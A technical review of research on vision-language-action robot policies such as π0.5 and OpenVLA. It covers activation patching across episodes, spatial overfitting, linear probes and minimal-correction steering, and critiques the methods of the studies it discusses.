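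Li calls this spatial overfitting and concludes that, for π0, "cream cheese" means the object at the place where the cream cheese used to be. Li designed the recombined tasks so that both the grasping place and the destination were familiar. With latent interpolation, the policy may therefore just be moving to one familiar place and closing the gripper, then moving to another and opening it, without any general skill of picking up cream cheese. Replaying a whole episode's activations in a different scene tests more directly how far such movements depend on remembered places.

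Newer policies are less rigid but still have this problem. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou et al., 2026) found that π0.5 followed an object moved by 10 cm, so it does not simply replay fixed coordinates. But when the researchers swapped two objects, it often reached for whichever one was in the demonstrated place. In all nine tests where they both swapped and shifted the objects, the arm tracked the object near the demonstrated place instead of the one named in the instruction.

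In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) moved the targets in LIBERO-Object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only placements where another VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. With ten commands executed between observations, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of attempts, X-VLA in 22.1% and π0 in 12.9%. Li's zero scores therefore don't hold for every policy or every displacement, though these moves were small and left the other objects in place. π0.5's success rate also depended heavily on the number of commands, falling to 40.2% at its default of 50 between observations.

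The standard benchmark can't reveal this because the target never moves in six of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks. Ide and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning can make a policy more rigid without affecting its benchmark score. On one task, π0.5 kept a perfect score in the standard positions while its success rate in the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

The likely cause is that the demonstrations always pair a name with the same place. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real UR5e arm by training one policy on 400 demonstrations in a single layout and another on 400 spread over four layouts. When the target was in positions neither policy had seen, the single-layout policy succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts and the four-layout policy in 30.

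## Swapping activations between episodes to find what drives the robot

A policy that reaches for the spot where the cream cheese used to be may have no internal representation of cream cheese, as Li suspected of π0, or it may represent the cream cheese's current location but act on something else. Activation patching can sometimes distinguish these cases, which produce the same behaviour. Researchers copy activations from one run into another and check which run the output follows. The technique comes from language models, where it usually covers a single prediction, and Grant and colleagues extended it to whole robot episodes.

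### Overwriting a whole episode

They first recorded a successful attempt at task A and stored the activations of certain layers at every time step. Then they put the policy in scene B, with the instruction for task B, and replaced the live activations with the recorded ones:

$$h_t^{B,\ell} \leftarrow h_t^{A,\ell}$$

Here $t$ is the time step and $\ell$ is the layer. Unlike Li's text latents, this edit discards the activations the network computed. Grant and colleagues overwrote the activations in the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. The method needs one recorded success per source task and no other labels.

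Where the hand goes should then depend on what the recorded activations represent. Suppose task A was to put a can of soup in a basket.

| If the activations represent | Soup has moved in scene B | No soup in scene B |
|---|---|---|
| An object | The hand goes to the soup's new place | The hand has nothing to aim for |
| A goal | The robot finds a new way to get the soup into the basket | The robot stalls or does something similar |
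| A fixed path | The hand goes to the soup's old place | The hand goes to the soup's old place and closes on whatever is there |

This reasoning only works if the rest of the network can still use the camera images after the edit.

### How often the robot followed the injected task

The study covers more than 420,000 rollouts on five VLAs and ACT, a small policy without language input. About 7,200 of those rollouts tested injection across tasks. To score them, Grant and colleagues compared the injected robot's commands with those from ordinary attempts at both tasks. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated:

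$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{A}) - \cos(a_t^{\text{injected}}, a_t^{B})$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means the command looks more like task A. The override rate is the share of cases with $\Delta_t$ above 0.05, after discarding near-ties between −0.05 and 0.05.

Discarding near-ties can change the result a lot. Suppose 40 of 100 commands clearly resemble task A, none clearly resemble task B, and 60 are near-ties. The override rate is then 100%, although most commands favour neither task. X-VLA is close to this example, with near-ties at 60% of its steps. Grant and colleagues therefore also report a rate that counts every case with $\Delta_t$ above zero.

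| Model | Override rate | With near-ties included | Success at the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% (52.8% by hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% (by hand velocity) | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The result for π0.5 holds under both measures. The figure for GR00T N1.5 falls from 57.0% to 6.7%, mainly because the second measure compares the hand's velocity instead of the commands. Near-ties explain little of the drop, since they make up only 5.6% of its cases. We can't conclude much about GR00T from a result that depends this much on the measure.

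SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two edits, one to its action expert, which gave 78.6%, and one to its vision-language part, which gave 25.6%. The π0.5 figure comes from the expert alone, so 78.6% is the fairer comparison. The SmolVLA edit was also weaker because, for technical reasons, it replaced only what each feed-forward part adds to the stream. Grant and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA interleaves its two parts, but the weaker edit could explain it too.

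Injecting a random direction of the same size into π0.5 made the robot fail, and its commands resembled task A in about half the episodes, as expected by chance. A rate near 50% may therefore mean only that the edit disrupted the robot. ACT can't serve as a control here because the injection left its commands bit-for-bit unchanged.

Even a high override rate doesn't prove that the hand retraced task A's path. When Grant and colleagues gave π0.5 task A's activations in shuffled order, the rate fell only from 100% to 87%. A better test is to compare the shapes of whole trajectories. The hand's path was closer to task A's in 91% of the episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86% on LIBERO-Spatial, but in only 46% of 24 episodes on the longer tasks. Injection often cut those long episodes short, which distorts the comparison.

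### The test on a real arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of π0.5 they had fine-tuned on 335 demonstrations for a UR10e arm. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table shows how often the robot did the injected task instead of the one in its instruction.

| Condition | Block task injected, toy task instructed | Toy task injected, block task instructed |
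|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight failures, the arm began by reaching for the toy and turned to something else only after it failed to grasp it.

Grant and colleagues then moved the source task's object 10 to 15 cm from where it was during the recording. In all 50 trials, the hand went to the recorded position and closed without grasping the object. When they swapped two blocks, the robot stacked them smoothly but in the wrong order. They call the injected activations a "coordinate-bound motor program" and argue that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move.

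### Why injecting the last layers amounts to playback

The 50 misses look like strong evidence for a fixed path, but π0.5's design makes them nearly inevitable. After the expert's last layer, only a small output step remains before the velocity that moves the noisy commands. If we overwrite that layer at every position, the velocity at each of the ten denoising steps is the recorded one, $v_k$, whatever the cameras show. The recorded commands were

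$$c_{\text{rec}} = \epsilon_{\text{rec}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k$$

and the injected run starts from new noise and adds the same velocities:

$$c_{\text{new}} = \epsilon_{\text{new}} + 0.1\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k = c_{\text{rec}} + (\epsilon_{\text{new}} - \epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

With the same starting noise, the two are identical. Grant and colleagues derive this in an appendix and confirm that matched noise reproduces the source action exactly. They reused the recorded noise on the real arm, so it received the old commands again, just as it would have if they had saved the commands to a file and played them back.

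Even a policy that located every object perfectly would miss under this edit, because nothing it sees can affect the motors. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an object from a goal or a fixed path. Without injection, the UR10e policy did reach for the displaced object. Grant and colleagues rightly conclude that "the coordinate locking belongs to the injected program", but this undercuts their claim that the ordinary policy is bound to coordinates.

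The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 and 1,693 episodes and got an override in 54 of 54 cases each time. They take this to mean that more demonstrations don't weaken the binding, but playback would give the same result with any amount of data.

The simulation experiments didn't match the noise, so each command carried a random error. In two test draws, the error was two to four times as large as the command. The override rate stayed high anyway, perhaps because fresh noise at each call averages out over an episode.

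Partial injection is somewhat more informative, since some live computation survives. Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and live activations in seven pairs of tasks. With a quarter of the mix recorded, the robot followed the injected task in 4 of 35 episodes, and with half recorded, it did so in 34. At a quarter, it completed its instructed task in only 19 episodes, compared with 34 without injection. So a small share of recorded activations mostly makes the robot worse at its instructed task rather than redirecting it to the injected one.

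### Edits that leave the scene in play

Patching further from the output leaves more layers to combine the new information with the visual input, but it may have very little effect. *STAGE* (2026) patched layer 16 of 32 in OpenVLA with activations from a prompt that named a different target. The action moved towards the one for the new target in only 37 of 100 examples, and on average it ended up slightly further from it.

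At every call, Chen and colleagues replaced everything that π0.5's action expert reads from the vision-language part with keys and values computed from another task's opening images and instruction. The hand ended nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none without the swap. For GR00T N1.7, the count was 121 of 200. Neither policy ever completed the other task, as expected, because the expert kept reading the same opening images and received no images of the hand approaching the object. The results show that the vision-language part can redirect the arm, but not whether it directs the arm to an object or to a location, since π0.5's expert had no view of the current scene.

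*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) most cleanly separates the target's identity from its position. It patched activations in three VLAs, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, using scenes with one household object on the left and another on the right. For example, the robot is told to pick up the apple, which is on the left. In the donor run, the objects have swapped places and the instruction asks for the banana, so the target is again on the left. If the patched activations encode "banana", the arm should now turn right, where the banana is in the current scene. If they encode "left", the arm should still go left.

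Two further donors complete the test. The table gives the predicted effect on the arm's direction.

| What the patch carries | Donor: other object, same place | Donor: other object, other place | Donor: same object, other place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requested object | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| The target's location | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| The layout of the scene | Changes | Stays | Changes |

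The study measures how far a patch moves the predicted path $p$ towards the path for the other object:

$$E = \frac{(p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}})\cdot(p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}})}{\lVert p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means no shift in that direction and 1 means the whole way.

In the early layers, activations patched in at the noun seemed to specify which object was requested. Transferring "banana" sent the arm to the banana's place in the current scene, not to its place in the donor scene. Activations patched in at the image positions in early layers carried the scene's layout. In later layers, activations patched in at the text positions seemed to specify a location, as did those at the image positions in π0.5. The action expert gets most of this information from a few layers. When the researchers masked all but layers 14 to 16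 of π0.5's 18, the robot succeeded in 67 of 100 real trials, compared with 64 when every layer was available.

So π0.5 can work out where the requested object is from the current images, which a policy that only stored paths could not do. But the patches cover only the first moment of each episode, for 13 object pairs in two positions, with both objects in plain view. They also show only that the network can locate the object this way, and a policy fine-tuned on repetitive demonstrations may rely less on this ability.

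### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied the ordinary behaviour of six VLAs in LIBERO-Object after swapping the positions of the requested object and another object. With five policies, the gripper almost always first closed at the requested object's old position. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

Then they blocked, one at a time, the two attention routes by which the instruction can reach π0.5's action expert. The expert attends to the words directly, and it also attends to image patches that have already attended to the words. By a stricter count, which excludes gripper closures that could have been luck, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times in 200. It never did so with the image route blocked, but did so 64 times with the direct route blocked.

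π0.5 therefore locates the object and uses that information, but the direct route pulls the hand towards the remembered place. In the original scenes both routes lead to the same spot, and blocking the direct one still left 199 of 200 reaches intact. Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this conflict. In π0, neither block produced any reaches to the moved object, which fits Li's view that its object names stand for places.

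How far the object moves also matters. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects in LIBERO-Goal to empty spots, π0.5 reached all of those moved up to 20 cm, 55% of those moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those moved farther. That would explain why the uninjected UR10e policy found an object that had moved 10 to 15 cm. It would probably have done worse if the object had moved across the table or if something else had taken its original place.

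### Which part of the network selects the task

Grant and colleagues argue that the vision-language part chooses the goal and the action expert turns it into movement. In SmolVLA, injecting activations into the expert sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting them into the vision-language part made the arm stall until time ran out. The first result may again be partly playback, but they have better evidence that the expert turns the goal into movement.

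They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless function words of the same length, and the robot completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes on LIBERO-Goal. They then set only the activations at the instruction's positions, in a single layer of the vision-language part, to their averages under the true instruction. Success rose to 137 episodes, about the same as with the instruction itself (139). Adding a single direction at all those positions gave 113 successes, while a random direction gave 6 and the edit for another task gave 2.

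Unlike the expert injection, this edit left the camera images and the whole action expert in use, so the robot had to carry out the movement itself. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language part. The edit worked in layers 2 and 5 of π0.5 and failed in layers 9 and 13, which suggests that the network processes the instruction in its early layers. The edit requires three rollouts with the true instruction and three with the filler. It can't show whether the restored goal is an object or a place, because the rollouts share one scene and nothing in it is moved.

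In a related experiment, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of LIBERO-Goal episodes when given a blank instruction. Injecting activations recorded during runs with the correct instruction into its whole vision-language part raised this to 80%. Those activations contained the instruction as well as the images, so the result doesn't separate the effect of vision from that of language, although Grant and colleagues cite it as evidence that vision dominates.

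### Blank, negated and changed instructions

Grant and colleagues tested the influence of language without changing any activations. They kept the scene fixed, gave each policy a blank instruction, and measured how often it still completed the original task.

| Policy | LIBERO-Object, correct → blank | LIBERO-Spatial, correct → blank | LIBERO-Goal, correct → blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 91% → 55% | 93% → 6% |
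| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 92% → 58% | 98% → 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 98% → 48% | 94% → 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | – | 97% → 0% |
| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | – | – |

The language instruction matters most on LIBERO-Goal, where the robot can't infer the task from the scene. Fang and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the language input from several VLAs.

Grant and colleagues' conclusion that language becomes necessary only when vision is ambiguous seems too strong. On LIBERO-Object the scene identifies the task, yet with a blank instruction π0.5 lost nearly two-thirds of its successes and SmolVLA lost all of them. The policy never saw a blank instruction in training, so it may disrupt the network as well as remove information. Jiang and colleagues instead used a random sentence, which also gives no information about the task, and their π0.5 still succeeded 65% of the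 time on LIBERO-Object, though only 12% on LIBERO-Goal. The two studies may have used different versions of π0.5, but the gap between their LIBERO-Object results suggests that a blank instruction does some harm beyond removing information.

When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts (97%), compared with 87% when told to do it. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy doesn't follow the meaning of instructions. It clearly doesn't handle negation, which robot demonstrations would be unlikely to teach. But "do not put the bowl on the plate" contains every word of the original instruction, so a policy that responds to "bowl" and "plate" would behave the same way. The result shows that π0.5 uses language crudely, which is alarming for a user who expects "don't" to stop a robot.

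A fairer test is to request something else that the robot could do. Jiang and colleagues asked for a different visible object in LIBERO-Object scenes. π0.5 went for the original target in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. On a real robot, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%, and GR00T N1.7 went for the original target even more often.

This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. In five such scenes, they found that OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and another VLA kept going to the scene's usual target, while π0.5 mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The findings may be compatible, because LIBERO-Object has only two target positions, so the place where the new object stood in training will often be where the old target is now. An arm that responds to the new name could then look as if it had ignored it.

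### Tracing language through the action expert

Rollouts show whether an instruction changes the outcome, but not where in the network it does so. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers involved in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Their October study uses 10,000 time steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and corrupts the instruction in five ways:

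- replacing a word with a synonym
- replacing a word with a more general one, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that isn't in the scene
- deleting the instruction

For each step they ran the policy once with the clean instruction and once with the corrupted one. Then they repeated the corrupted run with one layer's clean activation, $a_\ell$, copied into the action expert just after the attention step. The effect of the layer is

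$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(\text{corrupted run with clean } a_\ell) - M(\text{corrupted run})$$

where $M$ is the squared error between the predicted velocity and the one that leads to the demonstrator's commands. Patching every layer this way is slow, so they did it only for some layers. For the full survey they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect from the gradient of the error:

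$$\text{effect}(\ell) \approx (a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupted}})\cdot \nabla M$$

This assumes that the error changes in a straight line as the activation moves from one value to the other.

By this estimate, reversed directions had the largest effect in both models, mostly in the early layers. Deleting the instruction also had a large effect, while synonyms and absent objects had little. π0.5 responded slightly more to changed verbs, and GR00T N1.7 slightly more to changed nouns.

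The estimate correlates with true patching at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but at only 0.089 for π0.5, which is no better than chance. The methods disagree most about directions. In four layers of π0.5, the estimate is close to zero, while true patching gives effects between −0.05 and −0.35. The layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are therefore much less reliable than those for GR00T, and we should trust only the layers that Wulff and Cangelosi patched directly.

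The signs of the effects are also confusing. By the formula, a negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced the error, as it should if the layer carries useful information about the instruction. But Wulff and Cangelosi interpret negative values in the late layers as evidence that the corrupted instruction sometimes helped, so the sizes of the effects are safer to use than the signs.

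Several findings fit the behavioural tests. Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 still succeeded 94% of the time on LIBERO-Long, the same suite, when given random nouns. Grant and colleagues found that a blank instruction cut its success from 86% to 57%. The strong response to directions makes sense too, because a scene with two plates doesn't show which one the user means. But Wulff and Cangelosi ran no rollouts and always compared the result with the original demonstration. If "left" becomes "right" and the policy correctly turns right, their measure counts that as an error. Their results can therefore show that a word affects the action, but not that the policy understood it.

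They describe their results as confirming those of Grant and colleagues, because π0.5's activations kept much the same overall structure even under corrupted instructions. But reversing a direction in GR00T N1.7 changed the overall structure of its activations very little and the predicted action a great deal. A stable structure is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores language.

The emphasis on early layers also seems to conflict with *Causal Analysis*, in which π0.5's expert relied on layers 14 to 16, but the two studies patched and measured different things. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the expert's own activations and measured any effect of the wording, at random moments in an episode. *Causal Analysis* changed what the expert receives from the vision-language part and measured only where the arm would reach at the start. The wording could affect the expert's early layers in other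 ways before the later layers receive the target's location, but nobody seems to have run both tests on the same episodes.

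## Linear readouts and minimal corrections

Injecting recorded activations can make a robot repeat something like a recorded task, but it gives little control over how the robot does it. Limiting how high the robot lifts a cup to 10 cm, for example, requires changing one quantity by a chosen amount. Buurmeijer and colleagues built a controller that does this by keeping the output of a linear probe, which they call an observer, within a chosen range.

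### Fitting the observer

At each layer, Buurmeijer and colleagues average the vectors at all token positions into a single vector $x$. The observer's reading is

$$\hat\xi = W \cdot x + b$$

where $W$ is a list of weights as long as $x$, and $b$ is a single number. To fit them, they run recordings through the frozen policy, store $x$ at each step, and pair it with the measured value, such as the height of the hand. They then choose the $W$ and $b$ that give the smallest squared error. For yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the gripper is closed, they fit a linear classifier instead. Each quantity needs its own observer at each layer.

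### Deriving the smallest correction

Suppose the user allows readings between $\xi_{\min}$ and $\xi_{\max}$. We want the shortest vector $u$ that puts the reading in this range:

$$\min_u \lVert u\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_{\min} \le W\cdot(x+u) + b \le \xi_{\max}$$

If the reading is already in range, $u = 0$. If it is too high, it has to fall to $\xi_{\max}$, and pushing it any lower would only make $u$ longer. Now split $u$ into a part along $W$ and a part $v$ at right angles to it, so that $u = cW + v$ and $W \cdot v = 0$. The reading changes by

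$$W\cdot u = c\,\lVert W\rVert^2$$

and the squared length of the edit is

$$\lVert u\rVert^2 = c^2\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The part $v$ adds length without changing the reading, so the shortest edit has $v = 0$. Setting the change in the reading to $\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi$ then gives

$$u = (\xi_{\max} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

When a reading is too low, $\xi_{\min}$ replaces $\xi_{\max}$. The formula comes from *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024), which used it to keep language models from writing toxic text.

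For example, take $W = (3, 4)$, $b = 0$, $x = (1, 1)$ and an upper limit of 2. The reading is $3 + 4 = 7$, which is 5 too high, and $\lVert W\rVert^2 = 25$. The correction is therefore $-\tfrac{5}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.6, -0.8)$. It moves the activation to $(0.4, 0.2)$, where the reading is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. This edit has length 1, while changing only the second number would require an edit of length 1.25.

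The size of the correction depends on the reading, unlike that of a fixed edit. The table applies both to three activations.

| Activation | Reading | Reading after always adding (−0.6, −0.8) | Smallest correction | Reading after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 2 | (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | −2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | −4 | None | 1 |

Babu and colleagues' PID controller also adjusts its strength, but based on the hand's measured movement rather than a reading from inside the network.

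Cheng and Amo Alonso minimise the correction only within each layer, because there is no simple formula for the smallest total edit across several layers. A small edit can also change behaviour a lot if later layers are sensitive to it.

### How well observers read states and actions

Buurmeijer and colleagues tested observers on π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 with recordings from LIBERO and DROID, and on OpenVLA with recordings from BridgeData V2, which, like DROID, comes from real robots. The observers recovered the hand's position with $R^2$ of at least 0.81 and its orientation less reliably, with $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. They detected almost perfectly whether the gripper was open, but recovered upcoming movement commands less well than position or orientation. π0.5 had the best average for continuous quantities, though not for the gripper. Each score comes from the layer that did best on the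 held-out data, so all the scores are probably slightly too high.

Action scores fall by about a third from LIBERO to DROID, which may be because DROID's demonstrations are more varied and its commands noisier. Both would limit a probe's accuracy. One operator may steer around a bowl on the left and another on the right, and the current image doesn't show which way the recording will go. If such choices and jitter accounted for 40% of the variation in the commands, even a perfect probe could reach an $R^2$ of only 0.6. The hand's current position doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on what the operator does next.

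It is less clear whether the type of model matters. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues report that actions are hard to read linearly in OpenVLA and easy to read in π0.5, and they attribute this to the models' designs. In the current version of the paper, they instead find that the gap between simulated and real data is larger than any gap between designs. Their data can't isolate the effect of OpenVLA's design because that model ran on a different dataset, with a single image and no joint readings.

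### The guarantee covers the reading, not the motion

The correction guarantees that the observer's reading is in range, but the robot's behavior may not match that reading. In the example above, suppose the motor command depends on the activation through different weights, $(4, -3)$. The command is $4 - 3 = 1$ before the correction and $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$ after it, so the arm moves as before even though the reading has fallen by 5. Such an observer could still have been accurate on the recordings if the reading and the command always rose and fell together there.

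Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which controlling the activations would also control the output. For every possible activation, the probe's output would have to equal the score obtained by running the rest of the network and evaluating the result. In a robot, that result also depends on the motors, friction and any objects the hand hits, so a linear function can't be expected to match the score.

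π0.5 provides a real case of an accurate reading that doesn't control the robot. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, fitted a probe for the fraction of a task that remains, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then used the same minimum-change formula in the first language-model layer to move the reading forward by a fifth of the task. Probes in the later layers showed no change, and the commands did not come to match those the demonstrator gave at the later point.

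This was a hard test because the camera images still showed the earlier moment, but the probe had already failed an easier one. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the probe's reading stayed nearly the same, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. The probe had probably learned to recognize what scenes look like late in a task. A second probe, trained on both original and swapped instructions, did respond to the change, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33. Anyone who wants to steer with a probe could first test it by changing the instructions in existing recordings, which requires no new data collection.

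Other work on π0.5 supports this. Jiang and colleagues could accurately read the newly requested object from the activations of policies that still mostly reached for the old one. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell successful from failed rollouts and used the classifier weights as steering directions in the action expert. Steering raised the average success rate on 15 simulated tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. However, they had to test whether to steer towards or away from the direction the classifier associated with failure, and they warn that a direction that predicts an outcome need not cause it.

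### Lift limits, grasps and objects

Buurmeijer and colleagues measured the robot's behavior using π0.5 in LIBERO and on a real DROID arm. They compared their controller with the unmodified policy, with extra wording in the instruction, and with value-vector steering, the neuron override that Häon and colleagues introduced.

In the first test, the robot had to lift objects by at most 10 cm, or by at least 20 cm, while carrying them. Each method had 100 rollouts on LIBERO-Spatial. The controller greatly increased the share of rollouts that met each limit, and the robot still completed most of its tasks. Prompting made little difference. Value vectors kept the lift within the 10 cm maximum in about 74% of rollouts but never reached the 20 cm minimum. Häon and colleagues had a similar result on their own robot arm, where the "low" neurons worked but the "high" ones didn't.

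The other tests concerned which part of an object the robot grasped or which object it chose. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated starting positions, and each test on the real arm used 50 rollouts per method. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers wanted.

| Wanted behaviour | Unmodified policy | Prompting | Value vectors | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
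| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller came first in every row, but its lead on the bowls is only three rollouts out of 50, which could easily be chance. Value vectors also worked well on the bowls, but on the wine bottle they made the preferred grasp much rarer than it was without steering. "Glass" is an ordinary word for the wanted object, while "at the base" describes a relation between the hand and the bottle, so choosing neurons by their words may work better for "glass", though this doesn't explain why "banana" worked less well.

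The comparison also favours the controller because the observers learned from labelled rollouts of the same task, whereas choosing neurons by their value vectors requires no robot data.

On the blender and oven tasks, the unmodified policy picked each object about half the time, so a small correction may have been enough to determine which one it picked. Jiang and colleagues' policies had a strong bias toward the old object, which would be harder to overcome. The mug task is better evidence that the controller can overcome a bias, because the unmodified policy grasped the rim in 86% of rollouts.

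A perfect score in 50 rollouts is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which is high when a failure could mean a metal fork in a blender. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and could complement filters on the robot's commands. They counted a rollout as successful if the robot handled the object it had selected, without testing whether it could finish the blender or oven task.

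### When clipping is enough

For the lift limits, Buurmeijer and colleagues also tried two methods that do not change the activations. One of them, action clipping, changes any command that would take the hand past the limit. It performed well on both limits, although it needed some tuning for the lower one. The arm can rise only a little in each control step, so the correction had to start early, and a safety margin of 4 cm made it start early enough.

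The other method, rejection sampling, draws several action chunks from the policy and executes one that meets the limit, or the one that violates it least if none does. It met each limit in less than 10% of rollouts, even with 100 candidates. The policy apparently almost never generates a chunk that leads to a low enough or high enough lift, so drawing more hardly helps. The controller's success suggests that editing activations can produce movements that the policy would rarely sample on its own.

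Clipping is still the better choice for a height limit. It requires no labels or access to the activations, and it acts directly on the commands, so it works even with a policy that someone else hosts. Internal steering is more useful when no simple rule on the commands expresses the preference. For example, a command to move the gripper 2 cm to the left can be the same whether the robot is about to pick up a fork or a banana.

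Even then, prompting is worth trying first. It raised the share of handle grasps on the mug from 14% to 46% without any labels. But it seems to have made the robot choose the banana less often, although the difference was six rollouts and could be chance.

### Labels, rollouts and computing time

The correction takes little computation because each edited layer needs only a weighted sum and an addition. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that it increased inference time by about 1%. Rejection sampling added 16% with five candidates and 583% with 100.

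Most of the effort comes earlier, in collecting and labelling the 50 baseline rollouts. A simulator or the robot's sensors can label height automatically, but someone may have to watch the recordings to label which part of a mug the robot grasped.

The number of useful examples can also be much smaller than the number of rollouts. The unmodified policy grasped the mug by its handle in only seven of its 50 attempts, so the observer had seven examples of the wanted behaviour to learn from. If the policy had never used the handle, the researchers would have had to record examples another way. The method can make a rare behaviour common, but these tests don't show that it can produce one the policy never performs.

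### The linear representation hypothesis for robots

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. Researchers can then read the concept by measuring how far an activation lies along that direction, and change it by moving the activation along the same direction. In language models, the usual examples are fairly static, such as whether a text is in English or French.

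Robot users often care about future quantities. For example, a user may care how high a mug will be after the next chunk of commands, which depends on both the commands and the current scene. In September 2026, Jeong and colleagues extended the hypothesis to cover such quantities and proved two theorems about it.

One of their examples, a small vehicle, shows the idea. Let $p$ be its sideways position and $\theta$ its heading, a small angle that is positive when it points left. It then drives a distance $d$ and turns along the way, which moves it a further $s$ to the left. Its new position is

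$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \theta d + s = (p,\ \theta,\ 1)\cdot(1,\ d,\ s)$$

The first list depends only on the vehicle's state and the second only on the commands. So if a network stored the first list, we could predict the result of any candidate commands with a weighted sum.

By the first theorem, such a pair of lists exists for any finite set of physical quantities, to any desired accuracy, if the lists are long enough. The theorem assumes smooth equations of motion, bounded commands and a short time horizon. Contact violates the smoothness assumption, because a gripper's force on a mug starts abruptly when they touch. The theorem also shows only that a suitable representation exists, not that training gives a VLA one.

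The vehicle example also shows why steering directions may depend on the robot's state. Driving one metre further moves the vehicle 10 cm to the left if its heading is 0.1, but 10 cm to the right if its heading is −0.1. An edit that always makes it drive further would therefore move it to the wrong side about half the time.

The second theorem, on steering, assumes that the probe is exact and that the policy's probabilities over chunks have a particular mathematical form. Under these assumptions, moving the representation by $\alpha$ along the right direction for the current state multiplies each chunk's probability by $e^{\alpha\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the value the quantity would have after that chunk, and rescales the results to sum to one.

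Suppose two chunks are equally likely, and that one leaves a mug on the table ($\psi = 0$) while the other lifts it by one unit ($\psi = 1$). With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of lifting rises from 50% to 73%, and with $\alpha = 2$ it rises to 88%. In general, the average of $\psi$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\psi] = \operatorname{Var}[\psi] \ge 0$$

so it never falls as $\alpha$ increases. If every available chunk leaves the mug at the same height, the variance is zero and steering has no effect.

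Jeong and colleagues present this form of policy as an abstraction, not a description of any existing VLA. The theorem therefore explains why linear steering might work, but it can't guarantee what a real policy will do.

### The test on OpenVLA-OFT

They then looked for the same structure in OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous commands. The robot's task was to put two mugs on two plates in LIBERO. They collected 788 states from 50 rollouts, and at 404 of those states they restarted the simulator 32 times to try different chunks of eight actions.

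A probe that did not use the actions estimated the white mug's current height well, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The same estimate was a worse predictor of the height after the action chunk, with an $R^2$ of 0.64. Adding a linear term that depended on both the state and the chunk raised the $R^2$ for that later height to 0.95. Neural networks did hardly any better, so the effect of an action seems to be close to linear in this model's activations.

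To steer, they edited the output of the last layer, just before the small network that turns it into commands, called the action head. They compared several directions:

- the direction of the ordinary probe for the current value
- the action-dependent probe combined with the derivative of the action head, which shows how a change in the activations changes the commands
- random directions
- the best local direction, which they found by trying small edits in the simulator

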